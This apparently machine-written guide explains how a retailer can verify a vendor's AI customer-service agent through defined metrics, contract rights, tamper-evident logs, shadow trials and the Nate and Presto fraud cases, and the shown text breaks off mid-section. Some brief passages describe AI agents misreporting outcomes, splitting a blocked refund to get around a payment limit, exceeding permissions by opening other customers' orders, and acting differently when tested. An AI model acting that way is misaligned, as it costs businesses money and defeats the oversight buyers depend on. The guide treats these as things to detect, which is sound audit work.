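# How to Verify What AI Agents Do in Real Use, Beyond Vendor Demonstrations

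## Why a demonstration says little about an agent in use

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund or placing an order, as well as producing text. A company considering buying one usually first sees it in a demonstration, where its vendor chooses the requests, the settings and the day. Verifying the agent means finding out what it does afterwards on production traffic, the requests it handles for real users.

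A hypothetical retailer is buying a customer-service agent to handle 40,000 conversations a month, 8,000 of which end in a refund decision. The vendor claims that the agent resolves 80% of conversations without a person and gets under 1% of refund decisions wrong. If both claims hold, the agent will resolve 32,000 conversations a month on its own and make fewer than 80 wrong refund decisions. The retailer needs to check these claims, which is hard to do in the vendor's sales meeting.

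### What an agent does, and the record of it

Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* gives the simplest definition of an agent: a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The model reads the request, calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next call, until it treats the task as finished. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The retailer's agent searches for the customer's orders, opens one, checks the delivery date against the returns policy, instructs the payment system to refund a certain amount, and tells the customer that the money is on its way.

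The full record of one such task, called a trajectory, contains the messages, the tool calls, the results that the tools returned and the final outcome. The outcome has to be checked separately, because the agent's last message does not prove it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the user the booking went through, although the database may not contain a reservation. In the kettle example, the closing message could be the same even if the payment system had rejected the instruction or the agent had refunded the wrong order.

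An agent's wrong action can matter more than a chatbot's wrong sentence. A chatbot that misstates the returns policy does harm when someone relies on the mistake, and staff may catch it first. When an agent wrongly issues a refund, the money has left the account before anyone reads the conversation. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* notes that a wrong assumption near the start of a task stays in the agent's working context and can influence every later step. For example, an agent that opens the wrong order may then apply the returns policy correctly to the wrong item. Even rare mistakes add up. If a task takes ten steps, each step independently goes right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, then only about 90% of tasks come out right.

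A success rate doesn't show how an agent fails, so the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, analysed almost 6,400 trajectories from its own testing exercises to add detail on how agents behave and fail. The retailer also needs this detail, because the same error rate can reflect different problems. It may be able to tolerate the cost of eighty wrong refunds a month if they are scattered at random, but it has a fraud problem if all eighty go to people who have learned which phrase triggers a refund.

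### What a demonstration leaves open

Demonstrations most commonly differ from real use in their inputs. A vendor knows which requests its agent handles well and can choose those. Real customers put two complaints in one message, quote the wrong order number, or never say whether they want a refund or a replacement. Success on a dozen tidy requests is therefore little evidence that the agent can handle messy ones. The agent may also behave differently if its underlying model detects that it is probably being tested. Researchers call detecting this "evaluation awareness".

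A demonstration also doesn't show whether people are secretly helping the agent. Many sensible designs send hard cases to a person, but a buyer who doesn't know about this will misjudge the cost, the speed at busy times and the number of strangers reading customers' messages. A vendor can easily have three engineers help with one demonstration, but finding enough people to help with 40,000 conversations a month is much harder.

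The system delivered may also differ from the one demonstrated, even though the buyer sees the same chat window. The vendor might demonstrate one model and deliver a cheaper one, or rely on another supplier's technology and later replace it with its own.

Two American cases show these gaps in unusual detail because investigators obtained the companies' internal messages. Both cases concern what the companies told investors rather than customers.

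### Nate: a shopping app and its "VIP" list

Nate was a New York start-up whose app promised to complete a purchase on any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did the work. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices statements to investors, filed a civil suit. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that the app's actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand. These are allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

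According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of an investment fund asked Saniger in February 2020 for the failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% for the company's target audiences and the sites they used most. He had told one investor that the rate was above 90%. The SEC says people were manually completing virtually all orders at the time. The fund invested $4 million that April. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a further round of about $34 million, an employee on the automation side confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate raised over $42 million in all.

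Before the fund invested, Saniger also arranged for the same employee to buy something through the app. The purchase appeared to succeed, and the employee concluded that the app worked as described. But a customer can't tell whether software placed an order or a contractor typed it in.

The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly finish any orders they placed later. The list is especially relevant to buyers because an investor who distrusted the demonstration and placed an order at home a week later would still have received special treatment if the account used a listed address.

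Prosecutors say that Nate tracked its true automation rate on an internal dashboard and that Saniger restricted access to it, giving as one reason that the data was a "trade secret". Most of Nate's employees did not know the rate either.

After a June 2022 news article questioned Nate's use of AI, the company failed to raise more money, and it closed in January 2023. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that both cases against Saniger were still at an early stage in June 2026. The criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November 2026. The civil suit had moved more slowly because the SEC had to serve papers on Saniger in Spain. The firm regards the matter as the first dispute over AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement, so it may show how well such allegations stand up when a defendant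 contests them.

### Presto: whose intervention counts

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the company settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The SEC (2025) ordered Presto to stop the violations and, after considering the company's finances, imposed no fine.

From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech technology from another company, Hi Auto, although Presto's filings used phrases such as "our technology". In 2022 Presto told investors that the product had completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically at its largest customer's restaurants. Hi Auto's technology had achieved those rates, and Presto had not independently verified the data, which Hi Auto supplied. Around September 2022 Presto began installing units with its own technology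 for new customers. A restaurant chain that relied on the published rates and signed up that autumn would have received a different system from the one that achieved them.

Presto's own technology depended on people. The original version transcribed the driver's speech for workers in places such as the Philippines and India. A worker entered the order, and the software read the confirmation aloud to the driver. The SEC found that this version needed a worker for every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

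Yet in January 2023 Presto reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, counting interventions by restaurant staff but not by the off-site workers. Several executives saw the problem, and one objected that month that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy while the AI was "doing NONE of the work". In December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed that restaurants using its own technology averaged 85% even on that narrow definition, and that only certain locations reached 95%.

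The retailer's vendor could do the same with its 80% figure. It might employ people abroad to finish the awkward conversations, and use "without a person" to mean without a person on the retailer's payroll. The claim could then be technically accurate even though the retailer was really buying an outsourced call centre.

The product stayed on the market after the SEC's findings. Mira (2025) reported in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix, Aims to Dominate Restaurant Drive-Thru Voice* that a venture capital group had bought Presto's assets in December 2024 and that the renamed company would keep its team, its customers and Presto Voice.

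These cases came to light because somebody investigated, so they do not show how many vendors use hidden workers. The conduct dates from 2019 to 2023, and agents have become much more capable since, so a vendor today probably has less need to fake the work. But the vendor's chosen inputs may still not resemble a buyer's traffic, and the delivered system may still differ from the one demonstrated.

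### What a fair demonstration proves

A staged demonstration achieves its result by some means other than the one the vendor claims. The practice is older than AI agents. Quinn Emanuel recounts the SEC's case against the truck maker Nikola, whose promotional video appeared to show a prototype driving along a road when it was rolling down a slope. In a fair demonstration, the vendor uses the product it sells, without undisclosed help, and says how it chose the requests and how many attempts it made beforehand.

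A fair demonstration proves that the agent can do the task at least once. That is worth knowing, since it rules out products that cannot do the task at all (on the government's account, Nate's app would have failed here). It is weak evidence of reliability. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates two measures that people easily confuse. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p at each independent attempt, then over k attempts:

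- the chance of at least one success, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- the chance that every attempt succeeds, called pass^k, is p^k.

An agent's chance of succeeding at least once and its chance of succeeding every time are equal for a single attempt, but they diverge quickly as attempts are added. If an agent gets a difficult refund right half the time, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. A vendor who films ten attempts will therefore nearly always have a successful one to show.

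A live demonstration with no selection among attempts is better, but not by much. Suppose the retailer watches the agent make five refund decisions, all correct. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 95% chance of getting all five right. An agent with a true error rate of 5%, which would make 400 wrong decisions a month instead of 80, still has a 77% chance, so either agent would probably pass. Even this calculation overstates how informative the demonstration is, because it assumes that the five requests are typical of the retailer's traffic.

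The retailer can learn more from a demonstration by bringing its own requests, taken from past conversations, so that the vendor doesn't choose the inputs. This does little to rule out hidden help, as the fund that tested Nate's app found. The retailer can also ask the vendor to state in writing which version is running and who else can see or act in the session, but that statement is only as reliable as the retailer's means of checking it.

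Better evidence has to come from observing the agent in use. NIST, the US standards agency, calls monitoring after deployment "a crucial practice" because AI systems vary and behave unpredictably. The monitoring methods are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for NIST, catalogues the gaps, barriers and open questions, drawing on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review.

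### Who needs the evidence, and what each can see

The buyer, the organisation that pays for and uses the agent, sees outcomes most directly. The retailer has its own order and payment records, hears its customers' complaints, and can compare what the agent told a customer with what happened to the money. Unless the contract gives it access, it normally cannot see inside the vendor's operation, so it doesn't know which model is running or whether a person in a call centre is doing the typing.

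An auditor can investigate further and, depending on the terms of the engagement, may examine the vendor's logs, staffing and history of software changes, where cases like Nate or Presto would leave traces. Those terms are a weakness because the vendor often pays for the audit and helps decide its scope and the period it covers.

Regulators can force a vendor to hand over evidence it would never volunteer, and some can act on advertising claims about AI. But they tend to act late, so a buyer who waits for them will have been running the agent for a long time by then. Prosecutors charged Nate's founder more than two years after the company closed, and Presto began to correct its statements almost two years after the first misleading ones.

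The practical work therefore starts before the buyer signs a contract. The buyer restates the vendor's claim so that records could show it to be false, and secures the right to those records. The buyer then runs a shadow deployment, in which the agent handles live work but its outputs don't take effect, so that staff can compare its decisions with their own. Once the agent is allowed to act, people check a sample of production records, and an AI judge (a language model that grades another system's outputs) checks more records than people can read. Testers then send the live service disguised requests that hide who sent them, which is the obvious way to get around a VIP list, and technical checks help to confirm that the running system is the one under examination. The remaining evidence comes from outside parties, through SOC 2 reports (accountants' signed opinions on a service company's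 controls), independent audits and certificates, and the legal powers of regulators.

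## Stating the claim and securing the records to check it

The retailer can't yet test its vendor's claims that the agent resolves 80% of conversations and gets under 1% of refund decisions wrong. The vendor hasn't said which conversations count, over what period, or who decides that a refund was wrong, so it could explain away almost any bad result by choosing convenient definitions afterwards. The retailer should get these definitions in writing before it signs.

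A Texas case shows why buyers need vendors to define their metrics. Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals AI tools that write documentation, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, Healthcare Dive reported. The two figures are equal, and a hospital could test neither without knowing which errors the company called critical or severe. The state's attorney general called the metrics "likely inaccurate", while Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by them. *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that Pieces must now disclose what any advertised metric means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor. A buyer can ask for both the disclosure and the audit in its contract.

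### Turning the claims into testable ones

The retailer might write its two claims like this:

| | Resolution claim | Refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One conversation | One decision to grant, reduce or refuse a refund |
| Population | Every conversation a customer opens, including those the agent hands to staff | Every refund decision the agent makes, whether or not anyone complains |
| Period | Each calendar month, with weekly figures | Each calendar month, with weekly figures |
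| Failure | A person on anyone's payroll writes, edits or approves a reply or action, or the customer comes back about the same problem within seven days | The decision or the amount departs from the written returns policy, given the facts in the retailer's systems at the time |
| Severity | Serious if the agent told the customer something false | Minor if the error is under $10; serious above that; critical if money goes to the wrong person |
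| Threshold | At least 80% resolved | Under 1% wrong, with every critical error reported separately |
| Disputes | A reviewer whom both sides accepted in advance | A reviewer whom both sides accepted in advance |

The severity classes are needed because a plain error rate gives a $4 overpayment the same weight as a $400 refund to a stranger. The retailer should also count wrong refunds and wrong refusals separately, because a vendor could reduce one by increasing the other. For example, an agent that refuses every request issues no wrong refunds, but it also refuses every customer who is owed one.

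Weekly figures matter because a monthly average can hide a bad week. If volume is steady, three weeks at 0.5% and one at 2.5% average 1%. The bad week may come after a software update or before Christmas.

Disputed cases could undermine the refund claim. Suppose two experienced employees apply the returns policy to the same 8,000 decisions and disagree on 3% of them, or 240. That is three times the number of errors the vendor is allowed. The retailer would have to clarify its policy before a 1% threshold could be a useful test. It's cheaper to find this out before signing, by giving both employees a few hundred old cases.

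### How the denominator changes the result

Suppose the agent hands 10,000 of the 40,000 conversations to staff and the vendor leaves them out of its calculation. "80% resolved" then means 80% of 30,000, or 24,000 conversations, which is 60% of the total. The retailer had planned for its staff to handle 8,000 conversations a month, but they would have to handle 16,000.

In the summer of 2026, Intercom, which sells customer-service software, changed a denominator in this way in the reports for its agent, Fin. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives an example with 1,000 conversations. Fin was active in 750 but had the opportunity to answer in only 500, because it was instructed to pass certain topics to staff. It resolved 250. The old resolution rate was 250 out of 750, or 33%, and the new one is 250 out of 500, or 50%.

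Intercom announced the change openly, and the narrower rate has a purpose, since an agent can't resolve a conversation it never got to answer. The company still reports resolutions as a share of all conversations under the name "automation rate", which stays at 25%. But if a contract had promised a "resolution rate" of at least 45% without defining it, the change would have let the vendor go from missing that target to meeting it without helping any more customers. The retailer can protect itself by defining the rate in the contract and asking for raw counts (conversations opened, attempted and resolved), from which it can calculate any rate it needs.

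The refund claim has the same weakness. If the agent gets 400 refund decisions wrong in a month, the error rate is 5% of refund decisions but only 1% of conversations. A vendor could also lower the rate by counting only errors that customers report, since few customers report being refunded too much.

### What counts as resolved

Vendors define "resolved" in different ways, and some charge per resolution. Intercom charges $0.99 for each, so the retailer's 32,000 resolutions a month would cost $31,680. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin counts a resolution when the customer confirms that its answer helped or leaves without asking for more. A customer who leaves in frustration therefore counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to staff. A customer who asks for a person, is first asked for more details, and then stops replying also counts.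 Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but a customer who gives up on the chat and telephones the next day may still count as resolved.

Zendesk, which also sells customer-service software, introduced a stricter test in May 2026. It waits 72 hours for any follow-up, then uses a language model to judge from the conversation whether the customer got a satisfactory answer. Only conversations that pass count as "verified" resolutions, and those that fail don't use up the buyer's paid allowance. The test screens out some cases where the customer left unhappy. However, the vendor's own system does the grading and reads only the text of the conversation, so it could pass one in which the agent promised a refund that never arrived.

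Repeat contact is harder for a vendor to define in its own favour, provided the retailer counts it across chat, email and telephone. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, measured how often customers tried again and how they rated the service. When the agent passed a chat to a person because it had detected frustration or scepticism, the retrial rate was 6 percentage points higher than in chats that people handled throughout, and ratings were 0.928 points lower. When it passed a chat on because the question was beyond its abilities, neither measure differed detectably. Ratings also fell in chats that the agent handled alone, but the study attributes this to the agent's communication style rather than a failure to resolve problems, so ratings alone would have made the agent look less effective than it was.

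Some customers never come back because they have given up, so the retailer should also read some of the conversations that ended in silence.

### Rights to secure in the contract

The retailer has the most bargaining power before it signs. It should ask for these rights:

- It receives the full trajectory of every conversation, in a form that software can read. This includes abandoned and failed conversations, and anything a person typed or approved, with the name of that person's employer.
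- The vendor keeps the records for longer than a customer has to dispute a refund, plus the time an audit takes, and stops deleting them once a dispute begins. The law may set its own minimum.
- The vendor gives notice before it changes the model, the instructions, the tools, the agent's information sources or its permissions, and each trajectory shows which version was running.
- The retailer or its auditor chooses which records to examine, from the complete list, after the period has closed.
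- An outside auditor whom the retailer appoints can inspect the vendor's systems and staffing, and those of any subcontractor that does part of the work.

The right to notice matters because an agent can get worse even when nobody has changed the agent itself. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) lists causes such as updated models, out-of-date search indexes, changed software interfaces and expired permissions. It describes the legal department of a large aerospace company, where an agent built by staff had begun to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how anyone would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, nobody could answer. The retailer depends on the same kinds of parts and can see fewer of them. The vendor won't know in advance about some changes made by its own model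 supplier, so the contract should also require the vendor to give prompt notice when it discovers them.

Nate's "VIP" list is a good reason for the retailer to insist on choosing the sample, because a vendor that knows in advance which conversations will be read can take special care over them. The subcontractor clause covers cases like Presto's, where the published success rates came from another company's unverified data.

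A small buyer may not get all of this from a large vendor, in which case it should concentrate on the records it can keep itself. The refund tool acts on the retailer's own payment system, so the retailer can log every instruction that system receives, whatever the vendor agrees to hand over.

### What a usable log holds

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit has to answer five questions about an action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. Even a very long log can leave some of these questions unanswered.

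Suppose the retailer's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. To check a decision against this rule, an auditor needs the order number, the amount, the time of the decision and the delivery date. If the log holds the first three for all 8,000 decisions but omits the delivery date, it covers every action and three of the four required fields, yet the auditor can't check any of the decisions against the rule. Nian and colleagues state more generally that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate", however many events the log holds. The retailer should therefore list the fields that each rule in its returns policy needs before it agrees a log format.

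The log also has to include context that is easier to overlook, such as retries, refusals and approvals. For example, an agent might try to refund $300, be blocked by the payment system, and then issue three refunds of $100. A log of successful actions would show only three ordinary refunds. The auditor needs to see the blocked attempt as well to recognise that the agent was working around a limit.

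Responsibility means recording who or what took each step, including any person who approved it. A vendor that secretly uses human workers could log their typing as the agent's. The outside auditor can check the log against staff rotas, login records and call-centre invoices, which are harder to explain away.

Evidence on how well existing agents meet these conditions is limited. Nian and colleagues scanned six prominent open-source agent projects and report 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. They reason that a system with such basic gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan looked for security flaws and didn't measure whether anyone could audit the projects. The researchers also used their own scanner and examined no commercial products, so the retailer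 can infer little about its vendor from these results. It can ask the vendor the five questions directly, along with a sixth that the paper suggests, about what happens when logs are missing.

If a vendor objects that detailed recording would slow the agent down, the paper's measurements suggest the delay would be small. The group's tool, Aegis, checks each tool call the model requests before it runs, allows or blocks it, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The model itself typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which would be about 96 in every 8,000, so the retailer could start by recording calls without blocking any.

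### Testing whether the log is complete

The retailer has to consider that the vendor might lose, remove or alter records. The simplest safeguard is for the system to number each record in sequence as it writes it. If the log jumps from 6,411 to 6,413, a record is missing. Deleting the last records of the month leaves no gap, so the vendor should also report the last sequence number every day.

An auditor can't use record numbers to find gaps if the numbers were assigned after the records were collected. HarnessAudit, a testing framework by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), collects some of its records from session files that the agent software has already written, sorts them by time and then numbers them. This is a reasonable way to put events in order, but the numbers will be continuous even if half the records never arrived.

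Sequence numbers also do nothing to stop someone from editing a record. A hash chain makes editing detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. In a chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new record together with the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If somebody changes record 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains, and digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

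A vendor that controls the whole log can still defeat a hash chain by editing record 500 and recalculating the fingerprints from there on. If it holds the signing key, it can sign the new version too. The retailer can easily detect this by having the vendor send it the latest fingerprint every day, because a rewritten chain would not match the fingerprints the retailer already holds. These checks don't show that a record was true when the vendor wrote it, or that the vendor recorded everything.

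For that, the retailer needs records that the vendor doesn't control, and the best of these is the payment ledger. The agent should have its own login to the payment system so that its refunds don't mix with those made by staff. Suppose the agent grants 5,000 refunds in a month and refuses 3,000. The ledger shows all 5,000 refunds, but the vendor's log has only 4,940. Reviewers find 70 errors among the log's 7,940 decisions, a rate of 0.9%, which would pass. If the 60 missing decisions were also wrong, the rate would be 130 out of 8,000, or 1.6%. The contract should therefore count a missing record as a failure until the vendor produces it, so that the vendor can't improve its error rate by losing records of its worst cases.

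The retailer should also check the refunds in the log against the ledger. If a refund appears in the log but not in the ledger, a customer may be waiting for money that was never sent. The ledger doesn't record refusals, so the retailer has to check those against its own copies of chats, emails and complaints.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a general version of this. The user's software, the agent and each outside service would keep separate records, with a shared identifier linking a customer's request to the resulting action. The service would record the request it actually received, whatever the agent reported. Kuehlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's records of itself can be useful but can't settle a dispute with a third party. For important actions, they add a public or shared register that nobody can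 alter undetected. The scheme fails if all the parties collude or if a service refuses to keep records. The proposal is not a standard. It was published in May 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it.

HarnessAudit used such independent evidence and found that agents often crossed a boundary while completing a task. Liu and colleagues gave agents 210 tasks, 38 of them in e-commerce, and kept the judging rules hidden. The framework logged tool calls, access to records and messages between agents, and it saved the state of the environment before and after each task, so the judgement didn't rest on the agent's own account of its work. With the same surrounding software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completing tasks and 0.34 for staying within its permissions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. Newer models have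 since replaced both, so the scores are dated.

Most agents did worst at using only the records the task called for. They tended to choose a sensible tool and then use it on the wrong record, such as another customer's order. A retailer that checked only whether the right customer got the right refund would miss that the agent had opened three other customers' orders while looking for the right one.

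The tests used simulated services, not real customers. Some of the logs came from the agent software's own session files. A dishonest vendor could alter that software, so the method protects less well against such a vendor than against an agent that misreports its work.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Full trajectories contain names, addresses, order histories and whatever else customers type. Keeping them for months is risky, and data protection law such as the EU's GDPR requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and don't claim to have solved it.

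Having no records is also a privacy risk, because nobody can tell where customers' data went. In *AudAgent*, Zheng, Chen and Hu built a monitor that detects sensitive data as an agent sends and receives it, and checks whether the agent's handling of that data matches its privacy policy. They found that many agents, including some running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to process social security numbers through outside tools. They designed the monitor for agents whose controlling software runs on the user's own device, but a retailer could use similar detection to mask card numbers before logging them.

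Masked records still have to contain what the audit needs. If the vendor deletes customers' names, the retailer can't see that one person received 40 refunds. Replacing each name with a code that stays the same from month to month keeps that pattern visible, and only the retailer needs the key linking codes to names. Delivery dates and amounts have to stay because the returns policy depends on them.

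Kuehlewind and Birkholz also suggest storing only the fingerprint of a conversation in a shared register, keeping the text in controlled storage, and encrypting sensitive fields so that only a named auditor can read them. Even a fingerprint shows that a conversation took place at a certain time, which is one reason to limit who can read the register.

A vendor can fairly object to some requests on trade-secret grounds. It may have spent years refining its agent's instructions, and the retailer might later sign with a competitor. But the retailer's own conversations and refunds, and the number of times a person stepped in, are hardly the vendor's secrets. Nate's founder allegedly hid the company's automation rate by calling it a trade secret.

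The two sides can divide access between the retailer and an outside auditor. The retailer sees messages, tool calls, results, human interventions and a fingerprint of each version's instructions and settings, which lets it detect changes to them without seeing their contents. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, examines the instructions, staffing and change history on the vendor's premises, and reports only its conclusions and any exceptions. Even the auditor may be unable to inspect some things, such as the inner workings of a model that the vendor rents from another company. Levy and Berger's checking tool marks such items "not externally verifiable" and lists the evidence that would settle them. The retailer's auditor should do the same, so that nobody assumes these items passed.

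## Running the agent on real work before it may act

Once the retailer has agreed its definitions and secured the records, it can start the shadow deployment, in which the agent proposes decisions on live work but staff still make them. Hospitals test diagnostic software the same way and call it a silent trial.

A silent trial can expose failures that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes software that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which infants will need surgery. On images set aside from the original collection, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of cases and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new patients, it scored 0.50 and flagged every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the score to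 0.85.

Customer-service agents can also misinterpret ordinary requests. Salesforce sells a "live chat" service, and when its Agentforce agent began talking to the company's own customers, it took some requests for help with that service as requests to talk to a person. A shadow run on real messages would probably have caught this before any customer saw it.

### The procedure

The retailer could run the trial in six steps:

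1. Its software copies every incoming customer message to the agent when staff receive it. The retailer decides which work to include, and includes nights, weekends and badly written messages.
2. The agent can look up orders and policies, but a stand-in replaces every tool that changes anything. When the agent orders a refund, the stand-in replies as the payment system would and moves no money.
3. The retailer's own system stores each proposal, with its time, amount and software version, before staff decide.
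4. Staff deal with the customer as usual, without seeing the proposal.
5. Reviewers who don't know which decision came from the agent judge the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.
6. If the agent meets criteria that both sides wrote down beforehand, the retailer lets it act in stages.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank with a large business in Brazil, tests its customer-service agents with stand-in tools. Tools that only read information can stay live. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the test version to the bank's systems, and the stand-ins, logins and data formats needed continual adjustment. The retailer should also change the payment system itself so that the agent has no permission to pay, in case a stand-in fails.

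The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Freshdesk, which sells customer-service software, offers a shadow mode that saves its email agent's drafts as private notes. Staff review and rate the drafts, for example for two weeks, and compare them with the replies they finally sent. But an employee who reads a draft before replying may copy its mistake, which would then count as agreement. By contrast, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a UK health service trial of chest X-ray software in which radiologists and other clinicians could not see any of the software's outputs.

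The reviewers need the same protection. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, warns that accuracy can look better than it is when the person interpreting one result already knows the other. Only two of the studies reported whether they had hidden one result from the person interpreting the other. Sixteen used cut-offs chosen after the results were known, which makes a finding less likely to hold up in a repeat study.

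If a vendor says that another customer has already run a shadow trial, the retailer should ask who saw the outputs and who judged them, because practice varies. Even in medicine, a worldwide review found huge variation in how hospitals run silent trials and a lack of clear guidelines for them, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

### From disagreements to an error rate

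The retailer makes about 2,000 refund decisions a week. Suppose that in a one-week trial the agent and the staff agree on 1,900 and disagree on 100. This 5% disagreement rate can be treated as the agent's error rate only if we assume the staff are always right.

For each disagreement, the reviewers see the facts, the returns policy and the two decisions, labelled A and B in random order. Each decision is reduced to what was decided and the amount, since the agent's wording might reveal which one is its own. The reviewers find that the agent was wrong in 30 cases and the staff were wrong in the other 70.

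Thirty errors in 2,000 decisions is 1.5%, but this rate is too low because it leaves out cases where the agent and the staff made the same mistake. Both might have relied on an out-of-date page of the returns policy, for example. Medical researchers call rechecking only the disagreements "discrepancy analysis". *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests when no perfect reference exists, says it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

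So the reviewers also check 200 of the agreements, chosen at random, and find one in which both decisions were wrong. Scaled up to all 1,900 agreements, that is 1,900 × 1/200 = 9.5 errors. The agent's estimated error rate is therefore:

(30 + 9.5) / 2,000 = 1.975%, or about 2%

The same calculation for the staff gives (70 + 9.5) / 2,000, or about 4%. The agent makes half as many mistakes as the people it would replace, but its error rate is higher than the vendor's claim of under 1%. It would make about 160 wrong decisions a month, while the vendor promised fewer than 80. The retailer might still want to buy it, at a price that reflects the measured error rate.

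Finding one shared mistake in 200 checked agreements leaves the estimate uncertain. At 95% confidence, the rate of shared mistakes could be as high as about 2.4%, which would mean roughly 45 among all the agreements and an agent error rate of about 3.7%. The agent's error rate for that week can't be below 1.55%, because the reviewers have already seen 31 errors. The vendor's claim fails anywhere in this range. If the reviewers checked 800 agreements and found four shared mistakes, the estimated error rate would stay at 2%, but its upper bound would fall to about 2.6%.

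At five minutes per case, a reviewer needs 25 hours to review 300 cases. But most developers also rely on people to judge their agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners who work on deployed systems and conducted 20 in-depth case studies. They found that 74% of the agents in use depended primarily on human evaluation.

### What a shadow run can't show

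During a shadow run, the customer talks to an employee, so the retailer can't see how the customer would have reacted to the agent. The retailer can test the refund claim this way, but not the claim that the agent resolves 80% of conversations, because that depends on whether customers come back within seven days after the agent replies to them.

The employee may also have done part of the agent's work. Suppose the employee asks the customer with the broken kettle for a photograph. The agent then sees the photograph in the conversation and correctly proposes a refund, but it might never have asked for the photograph on its own. The retailer can record what the agent would have said at each turn and count how often it would have asked for the missing fact.

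The run also doesn't show what follows from the agent's actions. If the agent accepts a certain excuse too readily, customers may learn to use it, but only after the agent has started paying out. The stand-in tools hide other problems. Alcobaça and colleagues say their method doesn't test the real systems' behaviour, delays or side effects. A stand-in that always reports success won't show what the agent does when the payment system rejects a refund, so the retailer should make the stand-in return errors about as often as the real system does.

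The agent's effect on staff is also unknown at this stage. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent trials in pathology can measure accuracy, speed and technical reliability on incoming cases, but can't directly show that the software reduces anyone's workload.

Nubank also simulates the customers, using a language model that plays a customer with a problem and replies to whatever the agent says. The simulated customers were far too talkative, writing 50 words or fewer in only 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers. Experts who read 100 conversations without knowing their source correctly identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones. Even so, the simulation correctly ranked the best and worst of four versions that the bank had already released, but reversed the middle two.

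The simulation also revealed a weakness in an open-weight model that Nubank was considering, which failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, against 2.4% for the model then in use. Nubank revised the instructions to reduce these failures before testing the new model with customers. In the live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no detectable change in satisfaction. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator, but the live results don't depend on how realistic the simulation was.

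### Releasing the agent in stages

The remaining questions need real customers, so the retailer should expose only a few of them at first. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software that routes agents' tasks, recommends replaying old cases, then a shadow run, then live use on low-risk tasks only, and finally a randomised comparison. The retailer's release might go like this:

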